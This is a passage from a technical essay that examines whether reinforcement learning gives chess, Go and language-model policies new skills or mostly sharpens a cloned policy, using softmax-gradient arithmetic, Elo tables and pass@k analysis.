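Here t is the number of training steps multiplied by the step size. The probability enters twice because a rare move seldom gets a push, and because a given push changes a small probability by less. While p is small, the equation is close to dp/dt = 2dp², and the time to climb from a starting probability p₀ to something much larger is about

t ≈ 1 / (2 × p₀ × d).

At the start, d is nearly equal to the better move's advantage. The learning time therefore grows roughly as 1 / (initial probability × advantage). Solving the full equation for the time to reach one half, with d = 1, gives:

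| Starting probability | Time to reach one half | Relative to a start at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.05 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 281 |

Halving d doubles every time.

A fixed amount of training can therefore produce a cut-off like the one in the Leela results even if no move is permanently out of reach. Suppose the training is just enough to lift a move from a probability of 0.3 when the move improves the expected score by 0.15. A move starting at 0.1 would have to improve the expected score by 0.55, and a move starting at 0.05 would have to improve it by more than 1, the difference between losing and winning.

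With more than two moves, learning can be much slower. Suppose the favourite has probability 0.90 and value 0.5, a better move has probability 0.01 and value 0.6, and a blunder has probability 0.09 and value 0.1. The blunder pulls the average value down to 0.465, so even the favourite has a positive advantage. The favourite's score rises 23 times as fast as the better move's, and the better move's probability falls at first. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. The policy has to stop blundering before the better move can gain probability.

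*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy gets close to the best action within about 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it takes over 7,000 steps, while the two-move formula would predict about 150. In the slow case, the policy first learns the action worth 0.9 because it tries that action five times as often as the best one. By then it very rarely tries the best action, which is worth only 0.1 more. Chess positions often contain a second-best move of this sort.

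Learning can take even longer when a good move depends on a later one, as a sacrifice depends on its follow-up. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of decisions in which the best action's score at one point keeps falling until the policy has learned what to do at another point.

### Moves that training never tried

The formula leaves out the weights that positions share, which let training on one position change the move probabilities in another. This sharing caused nearly all the gains in these two studies. Shen and colleagues used different board positions for their training and test puzzles, and self-play would hardly ever reach one of the Leela test puzzles by chance. So in almost every recovery and tail discovery, the correct move rose in probability or rank in a position where the agent had never tried it during training.

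Suppose a single weight adds to the score of any queen sacrifice that opens a line to the enemy king. The policy plays such a sacrifice with probability 0.2 in position X and 0.001 in position Y. Reinforcement learning only on X, where the sacrifice wins, raises its probability there to 0.8, which multiplies the odds by 16. The score in Y increases by the same amount, so the odds there are also multiplied by 16, and the probability rises to about 0.016. If training continues until the sacrifice has a probability of 0.996 in X, its probability in Y reaches about one half.

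The starting probability of a move in a test position is therefore a proxy for how often the policy tries moves of the same kind in its training positions. A move that is rare in one position can quickly become more probable if it belongs to a common and successful type. If the policy hardly ever tries moves of that type in any position, the increase takes as long as the table above shows. Low starting probability generally predicts slow learning, but a particular move may still be learned quickly.

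The size of the changes in the Leela network fits this account. At recovered positions, the correct move typically started near 0.30 and gained about 36 percentage points, which multiplies its odds by roughly 4.5. The same multiplier would raise a move from 0.01 to about 0.04. So even if what the network learned from self-play had transferred fully to the tail positions, changes this large would have left most of those moves well short of first place. Longer training might have produced larger shifts, but nobody has reported the experiment.

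Sharing weights between positions also spreads mistakes. A weight that favours sound sacrifices favours unsound ones too, until training adjusts other weights to distinguish the two. Mei and Osband construct a case in which two positions pull a shared weight in opposite directions, and their own improved training method gets stuck at a suboptimal policy. Something similar may have happened in a puzzle illustrated by Miłosz and colleagues, where several knight moves uncover an attack on the king but only the one that gives double check wins. The main variant raised the probability of a losing discovered check from 0.31 to 0.60.

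## Comparing the RL policy with a sharpened clone

In the knight puzzle, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the clone's most likely move from 0.31 to 0.60. The network may have learned nothing about the position, because sharpening would also raise that probability. But sharpening has a predictable effect on every other move too, so it can serve as a null hypothesis. The RL policy can be compared with a sharpened copy of the clone, and only differences between the two could be evidence of a new skill.

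### The power transform

The usual way to sharpen a policy extends the earlier cubing example to any power α:

p_α(a|s) = p(a|s)^α / Σ p(b|s)^α

The sum runs over all legal moves b. With α = 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. An α of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, an α below 1 flattens it, and a very large α makes the clone almost always play its most probable move. Many papers report the temperature, 1/α, instead.

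The transform multiplies the log-odds between any two moves by α, so α can be calculated from one pair of moves and checked against the others. Suppose an RL policy turned the same three probabilities into 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. The first and second moves give an α of about 2.7, but the first and third give about 1.5. No single α produces this policy, even though the most likely move is unchanged.

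Raising move probabilities to a power keeps the moves in the same order, so a new top move rules out this kind of sharpening in that position without any fitting. The top move changed in all 1,595 positions that the main variant of Miłosz and colleagues recovered, which are about 0.7% of the puzzle set. In over 200,000 positions, the starting network's top move led the runner-up by more than 0.6, and neither anchored variant replaced a correct top move in any of them.

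### Sharpening whole lines of play

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, apply the power to whole sequences. They work with a language model's answers, but the arithmetic is the same for lines of play. Suppose the clone plays A with probability 0.6 and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways. It plays B with probability 0.4 and always continues in the same way. Each line through A has probability 0.06, and the single line through B has probability 0.4. Squaring each line's probability and adding the results for each move gives 10 × 0.0036 = 0.036 for A and 0.16 for B.

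| First move | Clone | Each position sharpened, α = 2 | Whole lines sharpened, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.82 |

Before rescaling, the weight of a first move a under the sequence version is

p(a)^α × Σ p(c|a)^α,

where c runs over the continuations. The first factor is ordinary per-position sharpening. The second equals 1 if the move has only one continuation, and shrinks as the continuations multiply. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a separate paper with the same short title, constructs a two-step case in which per-position sharpening makes a first choice as unlikely as one wants while sequence sharpening prefers it. The formula shows how much spread this takes. With α = 2, a move with one continuation overtakes a rival that the clone plays nine times as often once the rival has more than 81 equally likely continuations.

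This could matter a good deal in chess. A sacrifice that leaves the opponent one legal reply has fewer continuations than a quiet developing move, so sharpening over lines should favour forcing play, which tactical puzzles reward. If reinforcement learning moves a sacrifice from third place to first, per-position sharpening can't explain the change, but the training may still have done little more than sharpen the clone's distribution over lines. The analogy is weaker in a real game, where an opponent chooses half the moves and has no reason to keep the line probable.

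Karan and Du used the idea to test how much of a language model's gain from reinforcement learning they could get without training. Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution is impractical because each step requires a sum over all possible completions (*Scalable Power Sampling*, 2026). Karan and Du approximated it by generating an answer, picking a random point in it, regenerating everything after that point, and accepting or rejecting the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version. This nearly matched the trained model on mathematics problems like those used in its reinforcement learning, and beat it on a coding test.

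*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) disputes that the power distribution explains the gains. It finds that samplers of this sort behave like a search for probable answers and hardly respond to α. The paper seems right that the sampler is a kind of search, which gives the starting model more help than a sharpened clone would get. The objection doesn't affect the more useful part of the result, which is that the procedure uses no reward and draws only on probabilities that the starting model already had.

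The two chess studies provide evidence only about sharpening one position at a time. Neither compared its RL policies with a clone sharpened over whole sequences of moves.

### How much of the change a power explains

Shen and colleagues fitted the power transform to the 50-million-parameter network whose moves they had sorted into categories. They looked for the single α that brought the sharpened starting policy closest to the RL policy across all puzzle positions, measured by KL divergence with the RL policy first. They then asked how much of the change this accounted for:

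explained share = 1 − (distance from the sharpened policy to the RL policy) / (distance from the starting policy to the RL policy)

Here distance means Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. The share is 1 if sharpening reproduces the RL policy exactly and 0 if it brings the starting policy no closer. They also repeated the fit with a separate α for each position.

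| Training steps | One α for all positions | Explained share | Median α, fitted per position | Median explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.05 | 0.03 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 0.09 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 250 | 1.27 | 0.16 | 1.47 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 1.27 | 0.14 | 1.52 | 0.39 |
| 750 | 1.35 | 0.17 | 1.72 | 0.49 |

The policy sharpens on average, but sharpening the clone with the same power α in every position accounts for only about a sixth of the change. With a separate α for each position, the median share explained rises to about half. By step 750, that share is at least 93% in a quarter of the positions and at most 8% in another quarter.

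The global α can be much lower than the typical amount of sharpening. Suppose the starting policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in each of five positions. Reinforcement learning changes these to 0.99 and 0.01 in four positions, which is sharpening with an α of about 3.3, and to 0.01 and 0.99 in the fifth. The best single α for all five is 0.97, so the fit would show no sharpening. The one reversal cancels the four cases of strong sharpening because the KL divergence is large when the sharpened policy gives very low probability to a move that the RL policy strongly prefers. A similar effect probably lowers the global α of 1.35, since the network's average entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over moves, fell by almost half during training, from 1.37 to 0.71.

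The per-position fits err in the other direction. If only two moves have any appreciable probability, raising the clone's probabilities to some power will reproduce any RL policy that keeps the two moves in the same order, so a share near 1 in such positions is only weak evidence for the sharpening hypothesis. These fits also overfit to sampling noise in the move probabilities.

Shen and colleagues also checked the logarithms of the probabilities, which a power transform would put on a straight line with slope α. The fitted slope rose from 0.99 at step 50 to 1.13 at step 750, while R², the share of variance that the line captures, fell from 0.68 to 0.56. R² mostly measures how much the RL policy still resembles its starting point, since a policy that training had left unchanged would score 1. The R² of 0.56 therefore can't be compared directly with the explained share of 0.17. The regression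 also counts every legal move equally, including the many that neither policy would play.

Two other factors complicate the comparison. First, training on reasoning traces had already flattened the original human clone, with a fitted α of 0.57, so some of the later sharpening may have reversed that flattening. Second, these fits use each move's total probability over all the traces that lead to it. If, in the earlier example, ten traces ended in A and one ended in B, sharpening the distribution over traces would raise B's probability from 0.4 to 0.82. Shen and colleagues' test would count this as evidence against sharpening.

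The evidence on how much the traces sharpened is inconclusive. The average entropy per token fell only from 0.536 to 0.492, but over a trace of 100 tokens, or 25 moves, the drop adds up to 4.4. If the entropy is measured in nats, that would shrink the effective number of traces by a factor of about 80. A small change per token is therefore compatible with considerable sharpening over whole traces. The obvious next step would be a fit to the traces' own probabilities.

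### Sampled play rewards sharpening

One can also compare the two policies by having the sharpened clone play games. The result depends heavily on how the players choose their moves. Suppose a clone gives a probability of 0.98 to a sound move and 0.02 to a losing blunder at every turn. If it samples its moves, it blunders at least once in 87% of 100-turn games. Squaring the probabilities cuts the chance of a blunder to about 0.0004 a turn, which lowers that share to 4%. If the clone always plays its most probable move, it never blunders, with or without sharpening.

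Miłosz and colleagues measured both kinds of strength in their Leela networks. For half of the training runs, and for one version of the starting network, they adjusted the temperature in each position according to the network's forecast of a win, draw or loss, using lower temperatures when the forecast was more certain. In one endgame with a mate available, the temperature was 0.008, equivalent to an α of 125, and the probability of the mating move rose from 69% to 100%. In a balanced opening, the temperature was 0.89, which barely changed the move probabilities.

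The ratings below are relative to the starting network when it chooses moves the same way. The margin of error is about 8 points for top-move play and 30 for sampled play. "Ordinary" means a fixed temperature of 1.

| Network | Temperature | Top-move Elo | Sampled Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Starting network | Adjusted | 0 | +361 |
| No safeguard | Ordinary | −0.5 | +660 |
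| No safeguard | Adjusted | +9.8 | +671 |
| Bonus for spreading probability | Ordinary | −119 | +357 |
| Bonus for spreading probability | Adjusted | −5.8 | +476 |
| Alternative penalty | Ordinary | +9.6 | +585 |
| Alternative penalty | Adjusted | +16.2 | +657 |
| Main penalty | Ordinary | +16.6 | +501 |
| Main penalty | Adjusted | +11.7 | +602 |

In sampled play, changing the temperature of the starting network gained 361 points, which was a larger gain than one of the variants trained with reinforcement learning achieved. In top-move play, the same change had no effect, and the largest gain from reinforcement learning was about 17 points. One trained network was 357 points stronger than the starting network in sampled play but 119 points weaker in top-move play.

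Among networks that used the adjusted temperature, those trained with reinforcement learning were still 115 to 310 points stronger. Not all of that advantage can be credited to new skill, because the adjusted temperature stays near 1 while a game is undecided and so leaves most of the possible sharpening undone. For a fair null hypothesis, researchers would sharpen the clone with a range of powers and use the strongest version.

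Miłosz and colleagues didn't enter a top-move version of the starting network in the sampled tournament, but we can make a rough guess at its rating. The adjusted network trained without a safeguard rated 671 in that tournament. Its average entropy was only 0.06, so it was playing its top move nearly all the time. In top-move play, the same network was only about 10 points above the starting network. The starting network would therefore probably have rated around 660 in the sampled tournament if it had played its top moves. If so, sharpening could reproduce nearly all of the largest gain in the table.

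Training seems to have taken probability away from costly mistakes in particular and left the choice among sound moves fairly open, rather than sharpening the policy everywhere. Miłosz and colleagues interpret the sampled ratings as a measure of concentration, and the more concentrated networks generally did play better. But the main variant at ordinary temperature gained 501 points with an average entropy of 1.56, only slightly below the starting network's 1.69, and it beat the adjusted starting network, whose entropy was 0.39. These averages aren't strictly comparable because they come from the positions that each network reached in its own games. Making costly mistakes less probable gives little benefit to a player who always picks the top move, because that player already avoids most of them.

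### AlphaGo's 80% win rate against its clone

AlphaGo's RL policy won more than 80% of its games against the clone it started from, and people often cite this as a measure of what self-play taught it. Silver and colleagues report sampling the RL policy's moves from its probabilities. They don't state how the clone chose its moves, but presumably it sampled too. So the result comes from the kind of play in which sharpening helps most.

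An 80% score corresponds to a gap of about 240 Elo points. Adjusting the temperature raised the Leela network's rating by 361 points, enough for an expected score of 89% against the unadjusted network. That result comes from a different game and a different network, so we can't use it to estimate how much sharpening contributed to AlphaGo, but it shows that a gain of this size can occur without any change in which moves a policy prefers.

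Silver and colleagues report no match in which both networks played their top moves, and no match between the RL policy and a sharpened clone. Their other results can't substitute for these matches. The RL policy won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations a move. In a separate tournament, the clone won 55% against Pachi without search, but Pachi ran 400,000 simulations a move, and Silver and colleagues don't say how the clone chose its moves.

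They also played larger clones against the clone of the size used in matches. The most accurate of them, which was 1.6 percentage points better at predicting human moves, won 69% of the games. Since a small improvement in imitation led to a large increase in wins, the RL policy's 80% win rate is weaker evidence that it learned new skills.

Two networks that always play their top moves will repeat the same game every time they start from the same position. Miłosz and colleagues avoided this by starting from a collection of slightly unbalanced openings and having each network play both sides of every one. If AlphaGo's two policies were matched in the same way, any remaining advantage would have to come from differences in their top moves.

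### Stronger than the players it copied

Even without reinforcement learning, a clone can outplay the people it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter networks on Lichess games between players below a rating limit. The networks' only input was the text of the moves. At a temperature of 0.001, which is close to always choosing the most probable move, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. A network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players at any setting.

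The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose every player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves at random. A perfect clone gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each bad move 0.1. Sampling from the clone finds the best move 40% of the time, as the players do, but always choosing its most probable move finds the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for single decisions, a clone that samples can't beat the best player if all the players face the same positions, because its average result is the average of theirs.

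In games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The expected chance of winning rose by about two percentage points a move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. Training on the strongest group gave no such benefit, probably because their errors varied less. Zhang and colleagues found that players in that data set agreed with one another more often in common positions.

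The vote fails when people make the same mistake. If the players in the example all chose the same bad move whenever they missed the best one, the clone would give that move a probability of 0.6, and top-move play would be wrong every time. Sharpening would also make sampled play worse. The vote fails in this way on strong moves that few people find, and probably on many of the hard puzzles where Shen and colleagues saw training reinforce a wrong move that was already the most likely.

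Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, used invented facts to test how the benefit of sharpening depends on independent errors. They generated text from simulated experts, each of whom knew only a fraction of the facts and had random errors in place of the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the time, a language model trained on the text answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert.

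They also describe a gain that doesn't depend on temperature. A model can combine a fact that only one expert knows with a fact that only another knows, and answer a question that neither expert could. So even a clone's top move may be better than any move its demonstrators would have played.

Beating the people in its training data does not show that an RL agent learned anything from reinforcement learning. The agent must be compared with the clone, sampled at the temperature at which it plays best. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect they found as the removal of errors and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

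### Better at puzzles and worse at chess

Top-move play removes the benefit of sharpening, but the result still depends on the task. The puzzle-trained Leela network gained 2.95 percentage points on the main puzzle set and about 8 points on puzzles rated 2400 or higher. These were top-move scores on positions it had never seen, so sharpening can't account for the gains. In full games, also with top-move play, its rating fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the starting network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

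Miłosz and colleagues attribute the collapse to training on a fixed set of positions that didn't come from the network's own games. There may also be a more specific cause, which they didn't test. Every puzzle contains a winning tactic, so a network trained only on puzzles for 2,000 steps may learn to play as if quiet positions contain one too.

Reinforcement learning could also separate puzzle accuracy from playing strength. The self-play run with the bonus for spreading probability and the adjusted temperature had the highest overall puzzle accuracy of any self-play run, 94.90%, but no measurable gain in playing strength. With a bonus a hundred times larger and a fixed temperature, the network still solved 83% of a smaller puzzle set but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the starting network. The tail discoveries of Shen and colleagues are new skills at puzzles, but it is not known whether they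 would win more games.

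## Success in one attempt and in many

An experimenter can give the clone more tries instead of sharpening it, and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose the RL policy solves a puzzle nine times in ten and the clone solves it once in ten. If its tries are independent, the clone's pass@16 is 81%. Reinforcement learning has made the solution far more reliable, but the clone could already produce it.

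### Calculating pass@k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a set of problems, researchers report the average. They don't know p, so they make n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Simply putting c/n in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average, because the curve flattens as p grows and an overestimate of p adds less than an equal underestimate takes away. The standard estimator avoids this bias. It considers every group of k attempts that one could pick from the n, and finds the share of groups with at least one success:

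1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one success in 10 attempts, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five miss it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5. Putting 0.1 into the first formula would give 0.41. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* applies the estimator to 1,024 attempts per problem and mostly reports k up to 256. The spare attempts matter, because with n and k both at 16 a single lucky success sets the estimate for that problem to 1.

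| Success rate per attempt | k = 16 | k = 256 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 23% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 56% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The first row gives the clone's quoted probability of playing move 37. In 16 visits to the position, the clone would almost certainly never play the move, but in 10,000 visits it would more likely than not play it at least once. If the clone catches up with the RL policy as the number of attempts, k, grows, then the clone could already succeed, but only rarely.

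The last row is the threshold below which Shen and colleagues count a move as part of the tail. Sampling 16 times will turn up a move just under that threshold more often than not, and a training group of eight attempts will include it about a third of the time. So what they call a tail discovery can be a move that the clone would have found in a few more tries.

On a single problem, the policy with the higher success rate has the higher pass@k at every k. So the clone's average pass@k can overtake the RL policy's only if reinforcement learning lowered the success rate on some problems. Suppose the clone solves each of two puzzles 10% of the time, and the RL policy solves one 90% of the time and the other never. With one attempt, the RL policy leads by 45% to 10%. The clone moves ahead at k = 7, and by k = 16 it leads by 81% to 50%.

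A lead for the RL policy at moderate k is weaker evidence of a new skill than it looks. Raising the success rate per attempt from 0.05 to 0.20 lifts pass@16 from 56% to 97%, even though the clone could already solve the task.

### Puzzles allow retries, matches do not

In a chess puzzle, the experimenter can reset the board and let the policy try the whole line again. A single-player game such as Minecraft also allows retries if the experimenter restarts the same world or picks new ones by a fixed rule.

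In a match, the policy gets only one attempt at each move, because the opponent then replies. One could count whether a policy wins at least one of k games, but a badly outclassed player who wins only 5% of games would still win at least one game in 16 about 56% of the time.

Sampling 16 candidate moves during a match helps only if something then selects the right one. Picking one at random succeeds exactly as often as drawing a single sample. Picking the most frequent candidate approximates top-move play, the extreme case of sharpening. Any further gain requires information about which candidate is good. Pass@k assumes perfect selection, which is possible in a puzzle because the solution is marked.

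AlphaGo's tree search selects imperfectly among candidate moves. It worked better with candidates from the clone than with those from the stronger RL policy. Silver and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of human moves.

The search formula makes this plausible. Suppose neither policy ranks the best move in some position first, but the clone gives it a probability of 0.05 and the RL policy gives it 0.005. A search guided by the RL policy then needs a hundred times as many simulations before it first tries the move as a search guided by the clone. Including a bad candidate does much less harm, because its average result soon falls behind and the search explores other moves instead. A policy that supplies candidates to a search should therefore spread its probability more widely than one that has to play its first choice.

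Reinforcement learning helped AlphaGo on the selecting side instead, through the games that trained the value network.

Silver and colleagues only presumed that diversity was the reason. The search used the same policy to predict the opponent's replies, so the clone may have helped by covering replies that the RL policy had stopped considering in self-play. The search also raised the clone's probabilities to a fixed power, and the RL policy might have done better with a power chosen to flatten its probabilities. That would be easy to test. If flattening helped, it would suggest that the RL policy still ranked the good candidate moves sensibly and had only become too confident.

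### Pass@1 and pass@16 in chess

Shen and colleagues measured both quantities during reinforcement learning on networks with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each size, they started from 8 to 11 checkpoints with different amounts of training on human games, gave each the same training on reasoning traces, and then ran 1,000 to 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Pass@1 rose throughout. Pass@16 rose only for the 20-million-parameter network, sharply at first and then more slowly. It stayed nearly flat for the larger networks, falling slightly in some runs. More training on human games could raise the larger networks' pass@16 further than the same computation used for reinforcement learning.

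Their explanation is that training amplified both correct and wrong moves. Three invented puzzles, each needing one move, show how these changes look at the two budgets:

| Change during training | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move, already likely, becomes likelier | 30% | 90% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| Correct move rises from the tail | 3% | 30% | 39% | 99.7% |
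| Favoured wrong move crowds out the correct one | 5% | 0.5% | 56% | 8% |

The first change accounts for most of the difference in pass@1 but barely affects pass@16, where the policy was already near the ceiling. The other two nearly cancel at k = 16, so a flat curve can hide both discoveries and losses.

The explanation fits the curves only loosely, though. The pass@16 figures leave out the hardest of the five difficulty bands, where one would most expect discoveries, because the networks rarely solve those puzzles. The sorting into amplified and discovered moves also comes from one 50-million-parameter network and covers single moves, whereas pass@16 requires the whole line. Counting the puzzles that each network gained and lost at k = 16 would connect the explanation to the curves more directly.

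The small network proposed more distinct candidate moves as training went on, which Shen and colleagues suggest may have contributed to its rise. It probably also started with more room to improve, which could also explain some of the rise.

Before any reinforcement learning, training on puzzle answers alone gave better pass@1 than training on traces followed by answers, but the traces gave better pass@16 for the 200- and 680-million-parameter networks. The gap between pass@1 and pass@16 therefore depends on the whole training history, and a flat pass@16 curve partly reflects how much variety the earlier stages had already introduced.

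Pass@16 also closely follows how well the networks originally imitated human play. Before reinforcement learning, the networks' prediction error on human games accounted for 89% of the variance in pass@16 and 77% of the variance in pass@1. A network that predicts human moves well seems to give some probability to more of the right moves, even when it doesn't yet favour them.

### The dispute over language models

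Most of the argument about pass@k concerns language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues asked whether these models had reached an "AlphaGo moment", citing move 37 as a strategy that an agent had discovered. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them as k grew.

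Yue and colleagues found many problems that only the starting model could solve and very few that only the trained one could. The gains came mostly from problems that the starting model already solved sometimes, where training raised the success rate above 90%. The starting model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, which is the opposite of what the same test found for move 37. As a control, they tested a model that had learned from a stronger model's answers. It beat the starting model even at large k, so the measurement can evidently detect new solutions when training supplies them.

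Their contrast with Go is less convincing. They suggest that reinforcement learning could discover more in Go because the game has far fewer possible actions and training started from scratch, while a language model explores only near what it has already learned. Later Go programs did start from scratch, but the AlphaGo that played move 37 used a clone of human players to guide its search. By the pass@k standard, that clone could find move 37 itself, given 10,000 tries. With 256 tries, a common budget for language models, it would have had only a 2.5% chance, so the move would probably have looked like something reinforcement learning discovered.

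Wu and colleagues separately count the problems that a model gains and loses through training. They define a model's support as the correct solutions it reaches within its sampling budget. Training can preserve, expand or shrink this support. On their benchmarks, more questions lost a verified success than gained one.

Individual entries in such a count are unreliable. If both models solve a problem 0.3% of the time, then with 256 samples each, the problem will land in the expanded group a quarter of the time and in the shrunk group another quarter, purely by chance. But if the models are equally capable and get the same number of samples, the two groups should be about the same size. The imbalance that Wu and colleagues report is therefore better evidence than any single problem in either group.

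The loss may be specific to certain training recipes. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter language model and applied reinforcement learning at different points in its training. When they first trained the model on worked solutions to the questions used for reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. Without this step, it raised both. They suggest that the worked solutions had already shown the model what it could otherwise have discovered, so reinforcement learning could only refine it.

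Some of the increase without worked solutions may have come from learning to follow the format. Bansal and colleagues showed the untrained checkpoints eight examples before each question because these models couldn't reliably answer in the expected form. They also rewarded formatting during reinforcement learning. A model that can do the arithmetic but writes the answer in the wrong form would fail at every k, then appear to gain a new skill once it learned the format.

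The reward formula matters too. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate, so an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.06. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average logarithm of the success rate, which makes the second improvement count 33 times as much. The connection with pass@k is exact:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

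Each power (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, so the new objective rewards pass@k at every k, with less weight as k grows. In practice, the method divides the update for each problem by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number of attempts. If only one of 16 attempts succeeds, that success counts 16 times as much as before.

On four mathematics benchmarks and two sizes of model, this method improved pass@k over the starting model in seven of the eight cases. GRPO, the standard method used for comparison, lowered pass@k at large k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that GRPO gives extra weight to problems the model already solves almost every time, and conjectures that this contributes to the decline when the training set holds many easy problems. The conjecture could also apply to the flat pass@16 curves in Shen and colleagues' chess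 experiments, which used GRPO and trained mostly on easy puzzles, but nobody has reported a chess run that tests it.

*KARL* (2026), a Databricks report on an agent that answers questions by searching documents, seems to offer stronger evidence of new skill. After three rounds of reinforcement learning, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher, on average, than the starting model's best score in 16. In a related experiment, 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts became at least partly solvable.

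But 16 failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a question. A model with a 3% success rate fails all 16 attempts 61% of the time, and it would succeed at least once in 16 new attempts 39% of the time without any training. A fair test would compare the trained agent with a second batch of attempts from the starting model on the same questions. The agent did improve overall, since a third of the partly solved questions became fully solved and hardly any moved the other way. It is much less clear how many of the failed questions were beyond the starting model's ability.

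### Lucky guesses, sampling settings and lost diversity

Guessing is a bigger problem in games than in mathematics because there are so few possible answers. A player in check may have three legal moves, and random choice finds the right one within 16 tries 99.8% of the time. With 35 legal moves, roughly the average in chess, random choice succeeds 37% of the time within 16 tries and 99.9% of the time within 256. In Go, with 250 moves, it still succeeds 64% of the time within 256 tries. A clone that catches up with the reinforcement-learned agent on single moves at 256 tries may have done no better than a random player.

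Yue and colleagues guarded against guessing by requiring programs to pass every test, choosing questions with complicated answers, and reading some of the reasoning themselves. In chess, requiring a whole line of correct moves also guards against guessing, since guesses are rarely right several moves in a row. It would also help to plot a random player's pass@k beside the clone's, which is easy to calculate from the number of legal moves.

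A clone that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 0.3%, so any claim that it can't do a task has to state how many attempts it made.

Sampling temperature can change the result as much as the budget does. Suppose the clone gives a wrong move a probability of 0.90 and each of five other moves 0.02, and one of those five is correct. At temperature 1, pass@16 is 28%. At temperature 0.6, the correct move's probability drops to 0.0017 and pass@16 drops to under 3%. Bansal and colleagues and *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* both use a temperature of 0.6.

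The second of these also keeps only the most likely options that together make up 95% of the probability. If that cut came after the temperature adjustment in this example, it would leave only the wrong move, and the clone would fail at every k even though the right move was still in its distribution. Language models apply these settings to each token instead of each chess move, but the settings have the same kind of effect on rare choices.

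The RL policy is usually more concentrated than the clone, so sampling both at the same temperature can make the RL policy appear to have lost abilities. In the earlier example, cubing the clone's probabilities lowered move C from 0.10 to 0.005. If C is correct, pass@16 falls from 81% to 8%. Sampling the sharpened policy at temperature 3 restores the clone's probabilities exactly, so the policy has lost variety but no information. If RL had changed how the policy ranked the moves by probability, no temperature would restore the clone's distribution.

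A better comparison would test both policies at a range of temperatures and use the best one for each policy at every k. If the RL policy's deficit disappears, reinforcement learning had only made the policy less varied. If the deficit remains, some solutions have probably become harder to reach, though it could also remain because a single temperature can't undo sharpening that differs between positions.

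Lost variety can still hinder further learning. In an experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, small networks first learned to solve mazes from examples and then trained by reinforcement learning on a million different mazes. With the two standard methods, pass@k ended up almost equal to pass@1, meaning that the network solved a given maze either nearly every time or almost never. Such a network has little left to learn from, since it learns nothing from groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail.

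## Long sequences built from moves the clone already makes

Pass@k on chess puzzles measures whole lines of play, whereas probability and rank measure single moves, so the two kinds of test can give different results for the same policy. The earlier clone gives each of 40 winning moves a probability of 0.5. If reinforcement learning raises each probability to 0.95, no move started in the low-probability tail and none became even twice as likely. But the probability of playing the whole line rises from about one in a trillion to about 13% (0.95^40).

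Sampling from the clone would almost never complete the line, so by that standard the RL policy has a new skill. Top-move play may give the opposite answer. It completes the line every time, without any reinforcement learning, if each of the 40 moves is the clone's most probable move in its position, but never if even one ranks second.

A clone can succeed often even if each successful sequence has a tiny probability. For example, a clone that picks at random between two equally good moves at each of 40 turns plays any particular sequence about once in a trillion games, yet it may win every game. Its chance of success is the total probability of all the sequences that succeed. Nobody can list all of those sequences for an ordinary game, but a forced mate has few enough to list.

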